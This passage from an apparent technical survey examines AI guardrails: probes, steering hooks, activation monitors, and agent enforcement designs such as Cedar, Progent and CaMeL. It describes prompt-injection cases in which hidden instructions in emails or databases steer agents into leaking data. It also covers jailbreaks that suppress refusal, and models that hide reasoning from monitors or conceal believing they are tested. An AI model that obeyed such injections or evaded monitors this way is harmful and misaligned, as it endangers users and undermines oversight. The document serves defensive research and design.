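
1. A teacher model receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes reasons that connect them. The researchers keep only the examples whose consistency score reaches a threshold, and train the guardrail model to produce the same reasons and verdicts.
2. The researchers use causal tracing, which tests how parts of a model's internal activity affect its output, to find the components involved in writing the reasons and those involved in the verdict. They summarise the activity of each group as a vector (a list of numbers). Training then penalises the model when either vector, or the difference between the two, departs from the pattern in highly consistent examples. Another penalty keeps the model's output close to what it was after the first step.

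The results below are for a model with seven billion parameters, averaged over five benchmarks of user prompts and five of model replies.

| Training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Without the first step | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Without the second step | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
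| Both steps | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

Most of the improvement in F1 comes from the filtered examples. The internal alignment step adds about half a point on prompts and slightly less than one on replies. Wang and colleagues also report less under-enforcement and less over-enforcement.

The consistency score measures whether the model's verdicts follow from its reasons, so a model can score well and still be wrong if its reasons are wrong. The model was equally consistent on prompts without the first step and without the second, but its F1 was more than five points lower without the first. DPO, a rival training method, had a higher consistency score than the full method (9.65 against 9.36 in that comparison) but a lower F1.

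The ratings come from model judges and may not be stable. The untrained model has identical F1 scores in two of the study's comparisons, but its consistency on prompts is rated 8.02 in one and 8.39 in the other. This 0.37 difference is larger than the 0.28 gain from the second step, although the fully trained model's score barely changed between the same comparisons. Wang and colleagues recommend more validation by people and calibration across several judges.

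An average consistency score also doesn't show the handoff failure rate. Suppose λ is 0.5, and 12 of a model's 100 outputs have perfect reasons (10) but a contradictory verdict (0), while the other 88 are perfect. The average is 9.4. A model that scores 9.4 on every output, with small flaws but no contradictions, has the same average. Only a count of contradictions would distinguish the two models. The evaluation also covers only text moderation, so it doesn't show how well the method works for images, long conversations or agents.

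### Probes and steering hooks

A model's activations, as well as its written reasons, can be evidence of what it has recognised. Activations are the list of numbers that each layer produces for every token of text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a vector, h.

A linear probe is a detector with one weight for each number. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results:

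score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

A high score means the activations resemble those from training examples that had the property, such as containing a harmful request. The weight vector w is also a direction in activation space, and the score rises fastest when h moves in that direction.

A steering hook changes the activations while the model is running. Unlike a tool-call hook, it has no separate action to stop. At a chosen layer it replaces h with h − αv, where v is the direction it steers against and α is the strength. If the probe reads the result at the same layer, its new score is

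w·(h − αv) = w·h − α(w·v)

so the score falls by α(w·v). If w and v both have length one, w·v is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Angle between w and v | w·v | Change in score when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | Falls by 2 |
| 60° | 0.5 | Falls by 1 |
| 83° | 0.12 | Falls by 0.24 |
| 90° | 0 | None |
| 120° | −0.5 | Rises by 1 |

Suppose a request scores 1.5 on a probe with a threshold of 1. A hook at 60 degrees to w with α = 2 lowers the score to 0.5, so the probe no longer flags the request. The model may still answer it, depending on what its later layers do with the changed activations, which the formula does not describe. A developer who judges the hook by the same probe will get the largest drop by steering along w, even if the answer stays the same. A perpendicular hook might stop the harmful answer but leave the score at 1.5. The probe should therefore read the activations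 before the hook changes them, and the developer should judge the hook by the model's output.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result, called the mean difference, is often not the best detector. An invented model with only two activations can illustrate why. The first activation is higher by one for harmful requests, but it also rises with how formal the text is. The second reflects only formality.

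The mean difference points along the first number alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so that formality cancels out. But steering along the probe's direction would change the second number as much as the first, so half of the adjustment would affect the model's representation of formality. The mean difference and the probe's direction are 45 degrees apart, even though both concern the same property.

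Researchers who edit facts stored in models had already encountered a similar problem. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate the layers in which a model recalls a fact, and then edited the weights there. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing poorly predicted which layers were best to edit.

### Experiments on detection and control

*AxBench* (2025) tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 for testing detection. For steering, the benchmark tries 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five to choose a strength and the other five to test it. It found that two directions can detect a concept equally well but change the model's output differently. It also reported that simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026)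 disputes that result.

The distinction matters more for safety if a model can recognise harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that software adds to end the user's turn. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests it accepted. Removing the markers made the models refuse much less often, which suggests that the refusal forms partly at those markers.

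Steering the models along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

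The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The second is weaker evidence because "No" is also a typical start to a refusal, so steering towards refusal would make it more likely regardless of how the model had classified the request.

Zhao and colleagues then built a detector, Latent Guard, from the activations at the end of the instruction. On prompts that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guardrail model. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Against such attacks, an operator may get more protection by acting on this signal than by adding a separate detector. However, the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal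 Separately* notes that the harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a probe trained on one category may miss another.

### Perfect detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. From the fifth layer onward, a probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things. The model still made up answers to about 70% of a larger set of questions about invented things.

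The mean difference also separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with it made the model invent more answers. The researchers built another detection direction from words in the model's vocabulary that typically open cautious or confident answers. Steering with this direction lowered the share of invented answers to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. The direction that best produced refusals was 83 degrees from this detection direction (cosine 0.12).

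Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the two directions in four models and treat this small overlap as a real property of the models, but the word lists may explain much of it. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while one promotes "It" and the other suppresses it. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of a link between recognising an invented thing and refusing to answer.

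The same study also found a case in which one direction worked for both detection and control. Gemma 2 2B normally wraps JSON output in extra code markers. A single direction separated outputs with and without the markers, and steering with it removed them from every test answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect. But a second direction, built from the activations for the two formats, was nearly perpendicular to the first. Steering can therefore succeed without a small angle between the detector and the control, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle cannot predict whether steering will work.

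Galeone and colleagues made a smaller adjustment, rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals of questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as a treaty that never existed, rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes detected hallucinations, but steering along a probe's direction corrected 0% of them across models of several designs and sizes. The paper therefore advises developers to pair the detector with another response, such as declining to answer or looking up the fact.

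### Comparisons at equal strength

One direction can appear to steer better than another only because the steering along it is stronger. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by scaling each direction so that one unit of strength equals the average gap between activations with and without a behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compared directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text. Their comparison is closer to what an operator needs to know, since strong steering can damage ordinary answers.

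Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions ranging from a probe adjusted for irrelevant variation, like the one in the two-number example, to the mean difference. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and tested two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The best probe in the series ranked a random example with the property above a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference.

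In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For positive reviews, it steered about as well as the mean difference, so a developer who tested only that property might conclude that probes are safe to reuse. An intermediate direction steered reviews better, by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

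Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another by fitting a map between their activations. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the study's preset categories. An operator who moves a probe and a hook to a new model should still retest both, because the probe may keep flagging problems that the hook no longer corrects.

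One method in *ChainSearch* (2026) finds a steering direction by optimising it directly instead of deriving it from a classifier or from averages. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. If that holds up, developers could use these connections to choose controls. They can't use the angle to a detector for this.

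### Detecting first, then steering

A pipeline can use one vector to detect a problem and another to respond to it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the first vector recognises harmful prompts and the second causes refusals. The pipeline applies the second only when the first matches the prompt. In tests with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, all seven models refused more of the harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless ones stayed largely the same.

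Sadeghi and Becker measured what this kind of design gains and loses. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions and steered it towards saying it didn't know. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. The middle columns show the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model declined to answer when they steered it on every question.

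| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Correct answers, steering only after a flag | Share of the gain on uncertain errors kept after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 | +2 | 65% |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 | +0.8 | 84% |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 95% |

In Llama and Qwen, waiting for a flag before intervening protected correct answers, but Llama lost about a third of the benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that the design should keep at least 80% of the benefit while doing no more than half the harm to correct answers, and only Qwen met both conditions. Gemma's result on harm depends on a single question.

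Steering barely affected confident errors in any model. A better probe would not change that, since these figures come from steering every question, whether or not the probe flagged it. A developer who tests the hook only on answers the model is unsure about would therefore overestimate how well it works on confident ones.

Another approach is to train the model so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the prompt and in the reply, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact, but *HARC* also describes attacks that suppress both directions before the model starts its reply. This complicates the case for relying on the harmfulness signal, since coupling does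 not help if an attack also stops the model from recognising harm.

An operator can also avoid steering and send a probe's flag to ordinary blocking code. The probe's direction then only has to detect the problem, not change the model's behaviour. Steering is more useful when the model should continue with the task but do it differently, for example by admitting that it doesn't know a fact.

### Activation monitors at Anthropic

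Activation monitors are becoming more important because models now reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An activation monitor can, in principle, recognise a problem that never appears in the text.

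Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success translating activations into text than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. According to Lindsey, such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

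A probe looks for a property that its developer chose in advance, while these descriptions can reveal something nobody had thought to look for. But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what they found. Descriptions are also harder to act on than scores. A system can block automatically when a probe's score crosses a threshold, but a person or another model has to read a description and decide whether it calls for a block. That reader can make the same mistakes as a guardrail model that gives reasons.

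## Designs in which detection and enforcement share one decision

In the software around a model, developers can prevent many disagreements between detection and enforcement by making each decision in one place. Many of the failures described so far arose because two pieces of software made the same decision separately: which field holds the text, what "true" means, where a match ends, or which threshold applies. Each of the five patterns below removes one of the two decisions. They take only a few lines of code, but most add some delay or extra refusals.

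### One decision function

Suppose the clinic's monitor alerts staff when a reply scores above 0.8, but its blocking code, which another team wrote a year later, blocks only replies that score above 0.9. The logging code copies the monitor's rule.

```
Before
  monitor:  if score > 0.8, alert staff
  blocker:  if score > 0.9, withhold the reply
  log:      if score > 0.8, write "blocked"

After
  verdict = decide(reply)
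  alert(verdict)
  enforce(verdict)
  log(verdict)
```

In the first version, a reply that scores 0.85 triggers an alert and is logged as "blocked", but still reaches the patient. In the second, all three components receive the same verdict, and a new threshold applies to all of them at once.

The program should call the function once for each reply and pass the result to each component that uses it. If each component called the function separately, a language-model detector might flag the reply on one call and clear it on the next. The log should still record separately what the enforcement point did.

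The main drawback is delay. A monitor that takes half a second can run in the background, but once the blocking code depends on its result, every reply arrives half a second later. An operator may also have a good reason to alert at 0.8 and block at 0.9. The function can allow for this by returning "alert only" for scores in between, which keeps both thresholds in one place.

### A verdict with every case handled

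When a verdict can take more than two values, the code that receives it may overlook one.

```
Before
  if verdict == "block":  withhold(reply)
  else:                   send(reply)

After
  match verdict:
    Allow          -> send(reply)
    Block          -> withhold(reply)
    Redact(clean)  -> send(clean)
    Escalate       -> hold_for_review(reply)
    Error          -> withhold(reply)
```

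The first version sends the original reply when the verdict is "redact". An old NeMo Guardrails flow could lose a correct redaction in this way. In the second version, the verdict is a type with a fixed list of cases. In some languages, such as Rust, a program that leaves out a case will not compile. Python does not check this itself, so developers need a separate type checker.

Adding a new kind of verdict then stops each program that receives verdicts from compiling until someone updates that program. This prevents verdicts from being silently lost but can delay a release. The compiler also can't check whether a branch does the right thing, so a "redact" branch that mistakenly sends the original reply still compiles.

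Callers can forget to handle one of the possible decisions, even when there are only a few. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service that returns "allow", "deny" or "skip". It returns "skip" only for batches of requests, when a condition ends the evaluation early. A program that stops only on "deny" would treat a skipped request as approved.

### One copy of the data

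A detector may check a cleaned-up version of a text while the system sends the original.

```
Before
  if not detect(normalise(text)):  send(text)

After
  clean = normalise(text)
  if not detect(clean):  send(clean)
```

In the tool-call version of this design, the pipeline decodes the arguments once, checks the resulting object, and runs that same object unchanged. This prevents the detector and the tool from decoding the arguments differently, and stops other components from altering the call after approval. It adds negligible delay. In the version for ordinary text, stronger forms of normalisation damage some harmless messages. The design also protects only the copy inside the pipeline, not a web page that the tool fetches later.

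Redaction needs a shared result as well as shared text. The redactor should apply the detector's spans and never search for the match itself.

```
Before
  if detector.finds_phone(text):
    text = other_pattern.replace(text, "<PHONE>")

After
  for span in detector.spans(text), from last to first:
    if text[span.start:span.end] != span.text:  withhold and stop
    replace the span with "<PHONE>"
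```

This design removes the second pattern, which might match different phone numbers than the first, and the comparison catches positions counted in the wrong unit. If there is a mismatch, the user receives none of the reply. The design doesn't suit detectors that return only a score for the whole text, because the operator then has to block the entire reply or ask another model to find the passage, and that model may disagree with the detector.

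### Unreadable results

The last pattern reverses a comparison.

```
Before
  if result == "unsafe":  block

After
  if result != "safe":  block
```

The two versions behave the same when the detector returns one of its two expected outputs. If the detector times out, crashes or changes its output format, the first version lets the item through and the second blocks it.

For agents, the extra refusals add up over a task. If 0.1% of checks fail at random and a task needs 50 tool calls, about 4.9% of tasks (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will have at least one refusal unrelated to safety. Retrying each failed check once would cut that to about 0.005% if the failures are independent.

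### Policy engines

Large applications often place their decision function in a policy engine, a program that reads rules written in a special language and answers requests from other programs. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source policy language and engine that Amazon uses in its cloud services.

One example of Cedar's use is a to-do list application. Without Cedar, the application runs four nested checks before showing a list, to see whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. A missing "not" would show the list to the wrong people, and adding a new user role would mean changing code in several places. With Cedar, one call checks whether the request is authorised, and the rules move to a separate file that an auditor can read without knowing the rest of the program.

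A request to Cedar specifies who wants to do what to which resource, along with any context the application supplies. Each policy permits or forbids a set of requests, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. For example, if one policy lets every user create lists and another forbids interns from creating them, Cedar denies an intern's request. An operator can therefore add a ban without first looking for permissions that might override it. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the same rules apply in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents.

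Cedar's designers kept the language small so that software could analyse it. A tool translates two sets of policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, which checks whether such formulas can be satisfied, then looks for a request that the two sets would decide differently. In one example, a developer rewrites the ban on interns and accidentally stops them from seeing their own lists as well, and the solver produces a request that exposes the mistake. Such analyses took 75 milliseconds on average. On three example applications that Cedar's own developers chose, Cedar answered ordinary requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, the language of a rival engine, Open Policy Agent.

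Open Policy Agent is more flexible about what it returns. *Open Policy Agent Deep Dive* (Hinrichs and Sandall) explains that both the request and the decision can be any JSON value, so a decision might be true, a name or a list of servers. The calling program has to know what each value means, which brings back the problem of interpretation. An example from Open Policy Agent lets only veterinarians read pet profiles and first sets the default answer to false. That line is easy to leave out, and a troubleshooting guide from policydev (2025) shows that a rule without a default returns "undefined" when it doesn't match. A program that refuses only on false would then allow a request it should refuse.

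Neither engine carries out its decisions. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes the engine's purpose as separating decisions from enforcement. In Cedar's guide, the application checks with the engine whether a request is authorised, then performs it or returns an error. An application that ignores the decision gets no protection. The engine makes decisions consistent across programs, but each program still needs its own test that it acts on them.

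### A detector's result as an input to a policy

An operator can combine a policy engine with a detector by putting the detector's result in the request's context. The clinic might write a Cedar policy that forbids sending any email flagged in the context as containing a phone number.

```
Before
  forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
  when { context.containsPhone };

After
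  permit(principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
  when { context has containsPhone && !context.containsPhone };
```

The first version can fail open. If the detector crashes and the application sends the request without the "containsPhone" field, the policy causes an error when Cedar evaluates it. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024), so if a broader policy permits the clinic's emails, the message goes out even though Cedar denies by default.

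The second version permits an email only if the field is present and false, so a missing result leads to a refusal. This works only if no broader policy also permits the email. Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, requires a policy to check that an optional field is present before reading it, so it can catch the first mistake if the developer has declared the field as optional. It gives no such warning if the developer has declared the field as always present.

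### Rules that contain their own response

Two systems for agents go further than a policy engine by tying the decision to its enforcement. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule contains an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec runs inside the agent's loop and checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Since the response is part of the rule, no separate code has to translate a match into an action.

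The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For a robot doing household tasks, the rules eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented all traffic law violations. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

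For agents that write and run code, the study reports that AgentSpec detected more than 90% of risky programs, but its counts by category add up to 333 of 422, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude 58 programs in two categories, which on inspection lacked the bug the agent had been told to include. Without them, the rate is 333 of 364, or 91%. Of the 31 remaining misses, 22 were programs that could leak secrets through side effects such as timing, and the rules flagged only three of the 25 programs in that category. The researchers wrote the rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that AgentSpec's language can express and enforce such rules, but they are weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described in advance.

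Rules written by a language model were less reliable. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code. On household tasks, 96% of the rules' flags were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, and since AgentSpec enforces even flawed rules, the robot would be unable to water plants.

### A decision function that returns the action

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate verdict. Its policy is a function that takes an agent's proposed tool call and returns the call that the framework will run. The function returns an allowed call unchanged and replaces any other call with a fallback, such as an error message with an instruction to try something else.

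```
Before
  verdict = check(call)
  result  = run(call)           # the verdict is easy to ignore

After
  result  = run(policy(call))   # only the policy's output can run
```

In the second version, a developer can't forget to act on the verdict, because the framework has nothing else to run. The function checks the rules that forbid a call to that tool before the rules that allow it, and blocks the call if none applies.

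A fixed policy would not suit every task, so a language model writes one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. An SMT solver determines that the new policy permits calls the old one didn't, and the change needs approval.
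3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to restrict posts to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If it fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver again reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how well the model writes policies, not the guarantee that permissions never grow without approval, since that guarantee does little if the approver always agrees. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo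 fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on correct and complete hand-written policies, and because hostile text in a tool's output might lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver now catches such changes, but someone still has to judge them. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls and doesn't address attacks on the agent's text. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and add that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

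### Permissions and data-flow rules instead of detection

Progent's function does not check whether a text looks like an attack. Some researchers argue that all enforcement should work this way. A detector that estimates will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause those errors. A rule that lets an agent email only three addresses still applies, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

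CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to the flow of data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that determines which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where every value came from and checks each tool call against security policies. A hidden instruction in an email can change the text of a summary or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step that the privileged model didn't write.

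This approach could enforce the clinic's rule without having to recognise phone numbers. The system would label everything from a patient's record as private to that patient and refuse to send anything derived from it to anyone else. It would block a phone number in any format, including one spelled out in words. But it would also block a harmless sentence such as "we have three appointments free on Tuesday" if the agent had worked that out from other patients' records.

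The labels have to stay attached to data whenever one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but the label was lost when it put the summary into its written instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent took the instructions as its user's request, and its privileged model added the email to its plan, even though each agent had followed its rules.

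Multi-CaMeL addresses the lost label by passing instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The lost label therefore made little difference against that benchmark's attacks, although an attacker who knew of the gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the most capable models.

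Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at a security company, list other gaps in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect a user who is tricked into pasting a malicious one. It does not inspect the agent's final answer, which might repeat a hidden instruction to a person who then follows it. Information can also leak through a program's behaviour. If the program fetches a page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. Under its strict policy, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Tallam and Miller suggest checking read-only actions lightly and reserving the full checks for irreversible ones, which would recover some of the tasks it failed.

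### Sovereign Agentic Loops

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar case for agents that manage cloud servers, arguing that a system should treat a model's output as a proposal and never as a command. In the prototype, the model submits a structured request with an action, a target, parameters and a reason. Software outside the model's influence checks the request against the real state of the servers, then carries it out with credentials that expire after the action. If the software can't read the request or complete a check, it denies the action.

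The prototype blocked all 2,500 unsafe requests in a test. Open Policy Agent rejected 2,325 (93%) for breaking a rule, such as a ban on deleting live databases. A second check rejected the other 175 because the reasons given for them contradicted the servers' measurements, as in a request to shut down a machine for overheating when its temperature was normal. The checks added a median of 12.4 milliseconds, of which Open Policy Agent took 6.8. The requests were simulated, and He and Yu assembled the test set themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that their rules covered the attacks they had thought of.

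The second check is a kind of detector, since it looks for signs that the model is mistaken or lying. It would miss a harmful request if the reason given for it were true. The guarantee from He and Yu also depends heavily on two assumptions. All changes must go through the checking software, which amounts to complete mediation, and the software must have all the information it needs to judge whether a request is safe. The second assumption is reasonable for "never delete a live database" but not for "never give dangerous medical advice".

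Permissions and data-flow rules work best when code can use names, amounts and sources to decide whether to allow an action. They can't judge the content of an answer, and a chatbot without tools has few permissions to restrict. Where both apply, these rules and a detector complement each other. For example, if the clinic's agent can email only the patient who is asking, a phone number that the detector misses reaches at most one person.

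### Whether sharing creates a single point of failure

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts, so a shared decision may seem less safe. If the monitor, the blocking code and the log all use the result of one function, a bug in that function affects all three, and the log will contain the same error.

The end-to-end miss rate depends on which part of the pipeline the operator duplicates. If a system acts when either of two detectors flags an item, and each detector independently misses 10% of harmful items, both miss 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If the detectors share a handoff that fails on 5% of flagged items, the end-to-end miss rate rises to 5.95% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95).

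| Design | Harmful items that get through |
|---|---|
| One detector, perfect handoff | 10% |
| One detector, handoff fails 5% of the time | 14.5% |
| Two detectors, perfect handoff | 1% |
| Two detectors, shared handoff fails 5% of the time | 5.95% |
| Two detectors, each with its own handoff that fails 5% of the time | 2.1% |
| Two detectors, shared handoff fails 0.1% of the time | 1.1% |

The objection is partly right. When handoffs fail this often, two separate handoffs let through about a third as many harmful items as one shared handoff. But repairing the shared handoff lets through even fewer, and is usually feasible. Handoff faults tend to affect every item of a certain kind, as in NeMo Guardrails, so a single test can reveal them. A detector's misses are scattered across inputs that nobody can list in advance, so a second detector is more valuable than a second copy of the decision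 rule.

A pattern, a classifier and a probe are diverse detectors because each can detect something the others miss. Keeping one copy of a threshold in the monitor and another in the blocking code adds no information about the item, and if the copies disagree, the result is a handoff failure or an unflagged action. An operator who wants a backup for enforcement can send the same verdict to two enforcement points. For example, the harness could refuse to run a tool while a sandbox withholds the network access the tool would need.

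Independence is a strong assumption even for detectors that look different. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives bounds that hold however the detectors' errors are related. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, together they miss between 0%, if they never miss the same item, and 10%, if they always do. With the 5% handoff failure, the end-to-end miss rate is between 5% and 14.5%. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless items, together they wrongly flag between 2% and 4%. When both detectors miss the same items, the second adds no protection and may still add false alarms.

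Detectors that share a data preparation step can fail together. If a faulty normalisation step deletes part of a message, every detector that reads the result misses that part. The deleted part reaches no one if the enforcement point sends the same shortened message. If the system must forward the original, at least one detector should read the original too.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

No gate can enforce every rule, even if its detection and enforcement always agree. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired by anything that follows. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that an edit automaton, which can also hold actions back and release them later, can enforce more rules.

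*What Can Be Enforced?* extends these results to agents, with an assistant that sends emails and transfers money as its example. The assistant has three rules:

- It must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a daily cap.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.

A program can check the cap and the withdrawal exactly. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Bob $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $50 and refuses one of $51. The first rule, however, relies on a fallible judge to determine whether an email contains personal information.

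The study is about a gate that must decide before each irreversible action. It proves that the gate can enforce a rule exactly (both soundly and transparently) if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the history so far whether the next action would break it. The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any questions about meaning.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has already been sent. If the gate refuses the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can wait. An operator can avoid the problem by changing the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property.

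A gate may also perfectly enforce a rule that doesn't mean what its author intended. Dantas and colleagues found that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Software can check a set of rules for some mistakes, but *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that if a policy language includes two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether that set ever blocks anything. Simpler languages that still cover caps and withdrawn access avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep a policy language small.

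### The limits of a fallible judge

For the rule about personal information, the judge's evidence limits how accurate the gate can be. Lowering the judge's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. A standard result in statistics gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for any fixed evidence and chosen miss rate. According to *What Can Be Enforced?*, no rule, combination of judges or wrapper that uses the same evidence can beat that rate. A second detector therefore helps only if it adds evidence or if the first one wasn't making the best use of its evidence.

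The study scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo with 23 judges. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, needed a threshold that blocked 78% of harmless items. A 5% guarantee required every judge to block everything, because the sample was too small. The method needs at least 19 known violations to guarantee 5%, and only half of the test's 35 were available for setting the threshold. An operator who wants a strict guarantee has to collect many confirmed violations first.

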